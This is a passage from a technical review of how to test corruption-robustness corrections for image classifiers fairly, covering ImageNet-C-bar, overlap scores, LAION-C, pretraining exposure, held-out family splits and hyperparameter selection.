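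Mintun and colleagues decided how to select the corruptions before they looked at any augmentation method's results, and they used only an ordinarily trained network to make the selection. Otherwise they could have chosen, even by accident, the corruptions on which those methods failed.

The ten corruptions they kept for ImageNet are blue-noise sampling, plasma noise, checkerboard, concentric sine waves, single-frequency noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction, which imitates light bent by rippling water. They differ from the ImageNet-C corruptions mainly in kind. An ordinary classifier does about as well on them as on ImageNet-C on average, although *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) describes corruptions from this work as "particularly challenging".

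### Errors on the two benchmarks

The table gives the average error, in per cent, that Mintun and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 networks on both sets. Like Yin and colleagues, they applied the corruptions in memory.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
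| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

DeepAugment alters an internal representation of each image. The result for DeepAugment combined with AugMix comes from a single run because it used an already trained network with different training settings. The other results are averages of five runs.

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is more than four points better on ImageNet-C-bar, where Patch Gaussian is only 1.1 points better than the baseline. A method can lose a lot between the two sets and still help on new corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix loses as much as Patch Gaussian but is still the best method on both sets, with an error 9.4 points below the baseline on ImageNet-C-bar.

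Three other methods also had higher error on the new set, by 3.4 to 5.1 percentage points. One was ANT, Rusak and colleagues' method of training a model on noise that a second network learns to make as damaging as possible. Its error rose the most, from 48.8% to 53.9%.

The new corruptions might be harder for any network that outperforms the baseline. To test this, Mintun and colleagues ran five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation.

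| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on weakly labelled images | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt-50d | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three of the five did better on ImageNet-C-bar and the other two did slightly worse, so the new set isn't harder in general. This supports the explanation that the augmentation methods do worse on it because its corruptions are less like their training material.

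The two EfficientNets make the comparison a little less clear. Noisy Student, which adds unlabelled images and noise to training, improves the network by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. Its gain shrinks too, although the network's error is almost the same on both sets.

These controls also show that benchmarks matched in difficulty for one model may not be matched for another. The two benchmarks are equally hard for the baseline ResNet-50, but the new one is 3.4 points easier for ViT-S. A tester using a different base model should therefore repeat the matching.

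### From training methods to post-hoc corrections

The methods in the first table all augment the training data, so they show how robustness transfers between corruptions but not how a post-hoc correction behaves. Mintun and colleagues came closer to testing such a correction in an appendix experiment. They took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, kept its weights fixed, and recalculated its stored means and variances on images augmented with each of the same recipes. They tested the resulting classifiers on CIFAR-10-C.

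Recipes closer to a corruption again tended to give lower error on it, though the relationship was weaker than with full training. So similarity can affect even a correction that replaces only a few stored numbers. The experiment was not repeated on the new set, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain on dissimilar corruptions.

*Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee et al., 2024) reports results on both sets for a correction that leaves the classifier unchanged. The correction cleans up each image with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in steps, and then averages the classifier's predictions for the original and cleaned images. The paper compares its own method, Decorruptor, with an earlier one, DDA. The table gives the accuracy gains at severity 5, in percentage points, for the version of Decorruptor that edits each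 image once, using 20 steps.

| Classifier | Correction | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DDA | +11.0 | +3.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Decorruptor | +11.8 | +16.0 |
| Swin-T | DDA | +6.9 | −0.4 |
| Swin-T | Decorruptor | +4.7 | +8.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | DDA | +4.9 | −0.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Decorruptor | +2.9 | +7.8 |

On two newer classifiers, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, DDA looks better than Decorruptor on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar it slightly hurts performance and ranks below Decorruptor.

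Decorruptor's larger gains on ImageNet-C-bar, the supposedly unfamiliar set, need a different explanation. Oh and colleagues trained it to restore photographs mixed with fractals and other abstract patterns. These mixtures may look more like ImageNet-C-bar's plasma noise and sine waves than like fog or JPEG compression. They did not measure the distance, so this is only a possibility. ImageNet-C-bar's corruptions are far from ImageNet-C's, but they may not be far from the ones used to develop a particular correction. The second distance is the relevant one, and overlooking it is a common mistake in using the benchmark.

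A difference in difficulty may also contribute. At severity 5, the uncorrected ResNet-50 classified 18.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly, compared with 25.8% of ImageNet-C-bar images. Mintun and colleagues matched the two sets on average difficulty across all five severities, so they may still differ at the highest one.

### The overlapping score

A feature distance is an indirect measure, because it predicts whether robustness will carry over without testing it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, test it directly. They train three networks with the same design: m₁ on images with corruption 1, m₂ on images with corruption 2, and s on clean images only. The robustness score R(m, c) is network m's accuracy on corruption c divided by its accuracy on clean images. The overlapping score is

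O = max{0, ½ [ (R(m₁, c₂) − R(s, c₂)) / (R(m₂, c₂) − R(s, c₂)) + (R(m₂, c₁) − R(s, c₁)) / (R(m₁, c₁) − R(s, c₁)) ]}

The first fraction compares how much training on corruption 1 improves performance on corruption 2 with how much training on corruption 2 itself does. The second fraction swaps the two corruptions. The score is 1 if the corruptions are identical and 0 if training on neither one helps with the other.

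Suppose the clean network scores 0.4 on both corruptions and each specialised network scores 0.8 on its own corruption. If m₁ scores 0.6 on corruption 2, the first fraction is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If m₂ scores 0.5 on corruption 1, the second is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The overlapping score is their average, 0.375. The first fraction is more useful than the average for testing a correction built on corruption 1, because transfer from corruption 2 to corruption 1 is irrelevant to that test.

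Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet categories. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably, even though they come from three families. Two network designs gave very similar results. The calculation required 30 trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor.

They also looked for corruptions that ImageNet-C doesn't cover, and found two with an overlapping score of zero against all 15. "Border" paints over the edges of the image in a single shade, and "obstruction" paints over a square somewhere in the image. The table gives corruption errors (lower is better) for an ordinary ResNet-50 and four networks known to do well on ImageNet-C.

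| Training method | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other ImageNet-C corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four are worse than the ordinary network on both border and obstruction. DeepAugment is the best of them on ImageNet-C but the worst on these two. The methods mostly have smaller gains on ImageNet-C-bar, but here most of them do harm, which shows how much the choice of distant corruptions can affect the conclusion.

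In a second paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) used the overlapping score to sort 40 corruptions into six groups. Five groups correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. They then measured how much accuracy 21 independently developed networks lost on each corruption. The losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same group and 0.10 when they were in different groups. The grouping therefore also holds for networks that were not used to form it, and it is a better starting point than the four ImageNet-C families for deciding which corruptions count as related.

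A developer of post-hoc corrections can calculate a similar score without training networks from scratch, using the results already in a transfer matrix like the one for AR2. The score is the gain on corruption 2 from a correction built on corruption 1, divided by the gain on corruption 2 from a correction built on corruption 2.

The test becomes circular if a tester holds out the corruptions to which a correction transfers badly and then tests that same correction on them, because a poor result is guaranteed. It's safer to use another method, such as plain fine-tuning, to measure how much the corruptions overlap, and to settle the list before testing the correction of interest.

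### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Hasan and Peng (*CrowdCC*, 2026) compare corruptions without training any network on them. They tested 26 models that estimate the number of people in a photograph, using 23 corruptions and four datasets. For each corruption, they recorded how much each model's error rose on each dataset, giving a profile of up to 104 numbers. The distance between two corruptions is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between their profiles. It is small if both corruptions raise the same models' errors most.

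The median correlation was 0.659 within families and 0.506 across them, so family membership made only a modest difference. The most correlated pair, at 0.944, was lens flare (optics family) and haze (environment family). Vignetting, which darkens the corners, and cast shadows were also in different families and had a correlation of 0.890. A split by family could put one member of such a pair in development and the other in the final test.

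This method is attractive for anyone who already has results from many models, but a high correlation is only a reason to suspect overlap. The overlapping score measures whether training on one corruption helps with another. Two corruptions can hurt the same models for different reasons, so Hasan and Peng kept both members of their close pairs. Haze arises in the scene and flare in the lens, so a remedy for one may not work on the other.

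*RADAR* (2026) uses how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer to predict how well the model will transfer to new data. In tests on ImageNet-C, it did especially well at severity 5, while an older measure called TransRate did well at severity 3. RADAR could help a tester choose between models, but it doesn't directly measure how similar two corruptions are.

### Where the feature distance goes wrong

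The minimal sample distance fails most clearly on brightness. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the average change in features may represent brightness badly because it is a single property that varies greatly between photographs. The distance works better on fog, where its correlation with error over the 512 recipes was 0.68, but it did not predict AutoAugment's error on fog.

Blue-noise sampling is a more serious case because it affected the benchmark. The measure placed it far from everything in ImageNet-C, although it is conceptually similar to impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suspect that the measure went wrong because impulse noise adds bright pixels and blue-noise sampling adds dark ones. The errors also suggest that the two corruptions are closely related. AugMix lowered the error on blue-noise sampling from 68.6% to 43.2%, and DeepAugment with AugMix lowered it to 34.9%. On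 the two sparkle corruptions, DeepAugment with AugMix changed the error only slightly, from 76.7% to 74.3% on one and from 32.4% to 32.9% on the other.

Without blue-noise sampling and checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have almost no advantage over the baseline. Their errors on the other eight corruptions are 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the baseline. AugMix still does better, at 54.3%. With only ten corruptions in the benchmark, misjudging one or two can decide whether a method appears to work on unfamiliar corruptions.

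The distance also depends on the network that supplies the features. When Mintun and colleagues replaced their WideResNet with a VGG network, the overall pattern was similar but most correlations fell, including from 0.65 to 0.53 for snow and from 0.27 to 0.08 for brightness. Training can matter too. *Robust-GCD* (2026) examines a mix of clean and noisy images in the features of DINO, a network trained without labels. The nearest neighbour of every noisy image was another noisy image, against 25% expected by chance, so the noise dominated the features. After further training to group images by category despite the noise, many noisy images moved close to clean ones of their own category. A distance calculated from features retrained in this way could understate how severe the noise is for the base model. Using the base model's own features avoids part of this problem, if the tester takes them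 before applying the correction.

To settle some doubts about similarity, the developer of a post-hoc correction can remove the development corruptions that seem related to a held-out one, rebuild the correction with the same amount of training, and see how much of the gain disappears. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) takes a similar approach with a classifier that separates normal images from faulty ones. Its full training recipe includes zooming out and changing the brightness over the same ranges as the test, so a second version leaves out those alterations and related ones. The full version is better on clean images, but the paper bases its robustness conclusions on the second. Both versions still include blur and noise, which the paper acknowledges may contribute to the results.

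## When the base model has already seen the corruption

A base model may already be familiar with a held-out corruption, even if the developer used nothing like it to build the correction. ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet's mostly clear photographs, so heavy blur and noise were largely new to it. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, including many that are grainy, blurred or heavily compressed. If a correction helps such a model on blur, it may have given the model a new ability or only brought out one it already had.

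### Damaged images in web-scale data

CLIP models learn by matching images to their captions. Open versions train on LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that a developer who starts from a pretrained model is also using all the data that model was trained on.

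Models can also pick up traces too faint for people to notice. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) showed that JPEG settings and camera types affect how image models represent a photograph. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) attributes this to correlations between such traces and the content of training images. For example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

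They also tested a post-hoc correction, a small layer trained to hide JPEG settings in a finished model's output. The layer also made models less sensitive to other traces, including some it had not been trained on. But those traces were new only to the layer, since CLIP, one of the corrected models, had already been trained on web photographs taken with many cameras and resized in many ways.

### Effects on the gain

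When a base model has already seen a corruption, a correction may have little room to improve the model. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6 for a large model trained without labels, so no correction could lower that score by more than 19.6 points. A small gain on such a model is weak evidence that a correction is ineffective.

A model that has seen a corruption may still handle it poorly. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports only 37.9% accuracy for one CLIP model on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise at severity 5. A correction may then gain a lot by making better use of what the model already extracts from the image. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) compares CLIP's internal representations of clean and severely corrupted bird photographs. Their average cosine similarity was 0.73, where 1 means the same direction, but the accuracy of classifiers built on them fell from 75–78%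 to 16–29%. Repairing only the later stages might therefore recover some accuracy, although a similarity of 0.73 doesn't prove that the details needed to tell birds apart survive.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly how far fine-tuning depends on earlier training. Teterwak and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on some styles of image, such as photographs and clip art, and tested it on another. Before fine-tuning, they scored each test image by how closely CLIP's representation of it matched CLIP's representation of the correct label. They removed images with very low scores, which were often mislabelled, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They then split the remaining images into two groups by score. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets, in per cent.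 CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to its original state.

| Test images | Original CLIP | CLIPood | Fine-tuned on the test style too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched to their labels | 79.0 | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| Poorly matched | 48.1 | 57.1 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining instead of learning new features. The final accuracies support this, but the gains are less clear evidence. CLIPood gained 9.0 points on the poorly matched images and 5.7 on the well-matched ones. It closed a smaller share of the gap to the last column on the poorly matched images (32% against 48%), but one dataset of wildlife-camera pictures accounts for that difference. Without that dataset, CLIPood closed about half the gap in both groups, and the whole gap for the well-matched images was less than one point.

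### Retraining CLIP without drawings

The most direct way to find out how a model depends on its training data is to remove some of the data and train the model again. Two studies did this for drawings and other renditions, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed only close lookalikes of the test images. They started with about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test image t, they removed every web image x that met the condition

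s(t, x) > maximum over ImageNet training images z of s(t, z)

where s is the cosine similarity between two images' CLIP representations. What remained was no closer to the test images than ImageNet itself. For ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's categories, this meant removing 8.3 million images. Accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%, so lookalikes explained little of CLIP's advantage.

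Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed a whole style of image from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. With a strict threshold, the classifier picked out 57 million photographs. They then trained CLIP on three collections of that size and measured its accuracy on test sets they had also cleaned.

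| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| A random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on photographs. This is compatible with the 2023 result because that experiment left many drawings in the training set. According to the 2024 classifier, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. CLIP apparently needed some drawings in training, but not a close match for each test drawing.

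*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) covers the steps between these two with a smaller experiment, in which CLIP was trained on different mixtures of images and tested on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding paintings, clip art and other styles but no sketches, 36.9% after also adding sketches of other objects, and 44.3% when the training data also included sketches of the tested objects. Related material therefore helps even when the exact style is missing. Training on some kinds of blur may likewise help a base model handle a kind it wasn't trained on.

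None of these experiments removed blurred or noisy images from the training data, so they don't show how much of CLIP's robustness to corruptions comes from having already seen them. Repeating the 2024 design for blur would require a classifier that can find blurred pictures among hundreds of millions, which is hard because blur, unlike drawing, has no clear boundary.

### How LAION-C works

Li and colleagues instead designed distortions that web-trained models are unlikely to have seen. Their benchmark, LAION-C, applies six distortions at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, which makes 131,040 images. It uses 16 broad categories, as Geirhos and colleagues did in their experiments.

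Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen participants also classified 11,400 images in a darkened laboratory, viewing each image for 2.5 seconds. The table gives the highest accuracy (%) among the 18 models with full published results, alongside the best human result.

| Distortion | Change to the image | Best model | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
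| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks and colour channels sideways | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 |
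| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other pictures | 53.4 | 35.7 |

Background cues may partly explain the models' large leads over people on the last two. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use the background that remains visible.

### Is LAION-C really new to the models?

Besides searching LAION, Li and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. One is the Fréchet distance, which compares two collections of images. A network, here a CLIP model, turns every image into a list of features. The calculation then summarises each collection by its average feature vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together:

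FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spread around them. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The distortions don't account for all of either figure. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) describes an attempt to recreate ImageNet by searching LAION for ImageNet's categories, and the result still looked unlike the original. Undistorted ImageNet photographs would therefore be some distance from LAION too, and a tester should measure that distance first as a baseline.

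The Fréchet distance also compares whole collections of images, so it can miss rare training images that match a corruption. Mintun and colleagues found that such rare matches are enough for a network to learn from. Li and colleagues based their Glitched distortion on a publicly available program for making glitched images, so LAION may well contain some.

Li and colleagues also argue that if models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is probably further from their training data. But more severe corruption also lowers scores, which is why ImageNet-C-bar matches the difficulty of ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues instead set the intensities so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess at the highest level, which built low scores into the benchmark.

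New distortions are also not always harder than familiar ones. The best model scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, one of the supposedly new distortions. Gaussian noise reduced a CLIP model to 37.9% on CIFAR-10-C, even though such noise is common on the web. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which covers 11 vision-language models, reports that even a corruption's strength doesn't reliably predict its difficulty.

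### What direct exposure buys

To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs distorted in the same six ways. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent and the gain in percentage points.

| Test images | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | +35.4 |
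| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | +42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | +27.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | +9.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | +25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | +42.8 |
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 | −0.6 |

Most of the images clearly contain enough information to be classified. At the highest intensity of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. The gains on Stickers and Geometric Shapes need more caution, because the paper's separate results for each intensity imply different starting accuracies, about 45% and 12% respectively. By those figures, the gain on Stickers was about 16 points rather than 43.

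As a test of a correction, this experiment covers only new photographs, because all six distortions were used in development. Li and colleagues don't recommend this fine-tuning as a way to make models robust, and they suspect that the fine-tuned model relies on cues people wouldn't use. A developer could test whether the correction transfers to a new distortion by fine-tuning on five of the distortions and testing on the sixth.

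The gains can still be used for comparison, like the direct gains in a transfer matrix. If a correction built without Vertical Lines raised this model's accuracy on that corruption by 10 points, it would have achieved about a quarter of the gain from direct training.

### The case against artificial distortions

LAION-C includes mosaics made of other photographs, which no ordinary camera produces, so a gain on it may be weak evidence of a gain on images with fog or a dirty lens. Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stand-in for unexpected inputs in general. A comparison of 40 models gives this some support. Their rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that, if there were no ties, 83% of pairs of models were in the same order on both. But this may only mean that better models do better on both benchmarks, and it doesn't show whether corrections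 that help on one also help on the other.

The objection is persuasive for a developer who expects blur and noise in use. Users benefit from better accuracy on blur whether the ability came from pretraining or from the correction, so familiar corruptions are a fair test here. Whether the base model has already seen a corruption matters for broader claims, such as that a correction will help with unforeseen damage or work on another base model. A correction that brings out what one model learned from the web may do nothing for a model trained only on clear photographs. Artificial distortions are a reasonable test of these broader claims, though six are a small sample of the possible damage.

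### When the training data are secret

Many developers don't disclose their training data, and outside tests can't reliably reconstruct it. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examines methods for detecting whether a language model was trained on a given benchmark, and those methods solved only 201 of 335 cases. Detecting whether an image model has seen a kind of blur is a vaguer problem, because there is no fixed set of files to look for.

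Training a classifier to detect the corruption from a model's features can be a misleading test of whether the model has seen that corruption. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on photographs with 22 JPEG settings assigned at random. A classifier could then identify the setting from the network's features only slightly better than by guessing. The network had seen every setting many times, but distinguishing them did not help with its training task because they were assigned at random.

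A better option is to apply the same correction to a second base model whose training data is public and which is otherwise as similar as possible to the first. If the correction helps a web-trained model on blur but not one trained only on ImageNet, the gain probably depends on pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends models trained from scratch or without labels, to reduce the risk that pretraining has leaked test information. But a model trained without labels may still have seen corruptions. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was trained on images that its developers had deliberately blurred.

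If the tester can access the secret model's image and text representations, they can also split the test images by how well they match their labels, as Teterwak and colleagues did, and report the gain for each group. This shows whether a correction helps only where the model was already strong. It doesn't show what was in the model's training data, since an image can match its label poorly just because the object is small.

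Testers can also invent distortions after the model's release and keep them private until the test. The model can't have trained on those exact distortions, but it may have seen similar ones, so testers can be sure only that the distortions are new to the correction and should not describe them as new to the base model. Testers could check whether the distorted images are still recognisable by fine-tuning a separate copy of an open model on them.

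## Splitting the corruptions and choosing the settings

Most corrections have settings the developer must choose, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) or the number of passes over the data. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that scores best, so every corruption used to compute that score becomes a development corruption. A fair test therefore needs a separate set of validation corruptions, so that the developer can compare settings as often as necessary without using the held-out ones.

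### The procedure

1. Group the corruptions into families before running any correction.
2. Give each family one role: building, validation or testing. Divide the photographs in the same way, so that no photograph appears in two roles.
3. Write down the candidate settings and the rule for choosing between them. For example, the rule could be the highest average accuracy on the validation corruptions, with at most one point lost on clean images. Include "no correction" among the candidates.
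4. Build one correction for each candidate, using only the building families.
5. Apply the rule to the validation families and pick the winner.
6. Freeze the winner, along with its settings and any code that prepares the images.
7. Run the base model and the corrected model once on the test families, and report the gain on every corruption.

The four ImageNet-C families are only a starting point for grouping the corruptions. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap considerably by Laugros and colleagues' measure, so a cautious tester would give them all the same role.

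The final test on the held-out corruptions has to happen only once. If a developer sees a poor result on fog and changes the correction, fog becomes a development corruption, and the next test has to use a new held-out corruption. With test-time adaptation, the model keeps changing during the test, so the developer freezes the settings and the update rule instead of the weights.

### Leaving out one corruption or one family

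A single split tests on only one family of corruptions, and the result might differ for another. Testers can avoid depending on a single choice by rotating which families they use for testing and validation. With four families, there are 12 ways to pick one for testing and another for validation.

In leave-one-corruption-out testing, the developer builds the correction on 14 of the 15 corruptions, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for each corruption. This is a fairly easy test because the developer still builds on two or three others from the same family as the held-out corruption. Leave-one-family-out testing is harder because it holds out the whole family, and it takes only four builds.

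Both designs assume the settings are already fixed. If the developer also has to choose them, the choice needs its own inner rotation, which makes the design nested. Suppose noise is the test family. The developer builds each candidate on two of the other three families, scores it on the third, and repeats this until each of the three has been used for validation. The developer then picks the candidate with the best average score, rebuilds it on all three families, and tests it on noise. The process then repeats with blur as the test family.

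The table gives the number of corrections to build for 15 corruptions in four families, where S is the number of candidate settings.

| Design | Settings fixed in advance | Settings chosen by validation | Total for S = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 1 | S | 8 |
| Leave one family out | 4 | 6S + 4 | 52 |
| Leave one corruption out | 15 | 105S + 15 | 855 |

The nested totals are kept down by using some builds twice. A correction built on blur and weather can help choose settings when noise is the test family and digital is the validation family, and vice versa. The 4 × 3 = 12 combinations therefore need only six builds per candidate, plus four final builds. For single corruptions, the 15 × 14 = 210 combinations need 105 builds per candidate, plus 15 final builds. Without this reuse, a program would build 100 corrections instead of 52 for families, and 1,695 instead of 855 for single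 corruptions. The extra builds add little work if the correction recomputes a few means and variances, but they can make fine-tuning impractical.

Running the simple four-way rotation for every candidate and reporting the one with the best average gives a score that is too optimistic, because the developer has chosen the settings by their scores on the test families. This shortcut takes 4S builds, or 32 for eight candidates.

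The nested design evaluates a method of making corrections rather than one particular correction. The four rotations may lead to different settings, and the deployed version will probably be a fifth, built on all the families. A tester who needs a result for one finished correction has to use a single split.

### An early leave-one-out test

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, ran a leave-one-corruption-out test on handwritten digits. They wrote 31 corruptions and, for each one, fine-tuned a small network trained on clean digits on the other 30, then tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning on all 31 raised average accuracy to 98.0%, a gain about six times as large.

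They chose 15 of the 31 for their benchmark and published separate results for these. The table shows some of the largest changes, with accuracy in per cent.

| Tested corruption | Clean training only | Fine-tuned on the other 30 | Fine-tuned on all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (a shifted digit) | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
| Canny edges (outlines only) | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
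| Scale | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 |
| Stripe (an inverted vertical band) | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 |

Fine-tuning on the other 30 corruptions worked as well for fog as including fog, but it made the network much worse on stripes and changes of scale. Accuracy rose on nine of the 15 corruptions and fell on six. The average rose only because of translation, as accuracy on the other 14 fell by an average of 0.6 points.

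These 15 results may be less favourable than usual, because Mu and Gilmer used similar experiments to avoid picking overlapping corruptions. But the average gain over all 31 corruptions was just as small. Results from a small network on black-and-white digits are also a poor guide to how much a current image model would gain.

### The dispute over ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) recommends using ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions to choose all important settings, then keeping those settings for every other dataset. This recommendation conflicts with Mintun and colleagues' objection that these corruptions are too similar to the test corruptions.

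The 2021 paper shows why careful tuning matters. It studies ways of adapting a model to unlabelled images, including entropy minimisation, which adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. TENT, an earlier method based on the same idea, had a published mCE of 53.5 with a ResNet-50. Entropy minimisation reached 51.6 after tuning on the four extra corruptions, and the paper's new method, robust pseudo-labelling, reached 50.5. Tuning entropy minimisation therefore lowered mCE more (1.9 points) than switching to the new method did (1.1 points).

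The chosen settings also worked on images without artificial corruptions. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, robust pseudo-labelling lowered the ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 54.1%. Rusak and colleagues (2021) then used ImageNet-D, a collection of images in six styles, including clip art and sketches, to compare two ways of choosing the settings. For each style, they chose the settings on either the other five styles or the four extra corruptions. The scores in the table are errors divided by AlexNet's error, as in mCE, so lower is better.

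| Base model | No adaptation | Tuned on the other styles | Tuned on the extra corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 |

Surprisingly, blur and noise were a better guide to sketches than other drawing styles were. One possible reason is that the base models are wrong on most images in two of the styles, infographics and quick doodles, so accuracy on those does little to separate good settings from bad ones. Leaving out one family at a time can fail in the same way if a validation family is too hard for every candidate.

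Mintun and colleagues' objection still applies to results on the 15 test corruptions, because each belongs to the same family as at least one of the four extras. Success on the 15 is therefore evidence of transfer within families. The bias from tuning on related corruptions may be small, since a learning rate and a stopping point can't hold much information about a particular corruption. For the ResNet-50 with robust pseudo-labelling, mCE improved more on the 15 test corruptions (26.2 points) than on the four used for tuning (20.6 points). But this comparison can't show how well the settings would work on unrelated corruptions.

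The two positions are compatible if testers use the four extra corruptions only for tuning and run the final test on something more distant, such as ImageNet-C-bar or collected images. A tester who wants to use the 15 main corruptions for the test can leave the extra related to each test family out of the tuning set, such as speckle noise when testing on noise.

### Oracle selection

Oracle selection means choosing settings using the test labels. It shows how well a correction could do with perfect tuning, but developers don't have those labels in deployment.

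Researchers who train models to work on new types of image faced this problem earlier. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the DomainBed test bed and compared methods under several explicit rules for choosing settings. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) recount in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* that no specialised method did better than ordinary training once the comparison was fair. A method is therefore fully specified only when its developers say how to choose its settings.

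Cygert and colleagues applied this lesson to test-time adaptation. They compared seven methods on five datasets: ImageNet-C, CIFAR-100-C (a version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 categories), ImageNet-R, the image styles of DomainNet-126, and ImageNetV2 (new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet). For most methods, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum (how much earlier steps influence the next one). They tried eight more combinations for EATA and SAR, which have further settings. LAME has nothing to tune.

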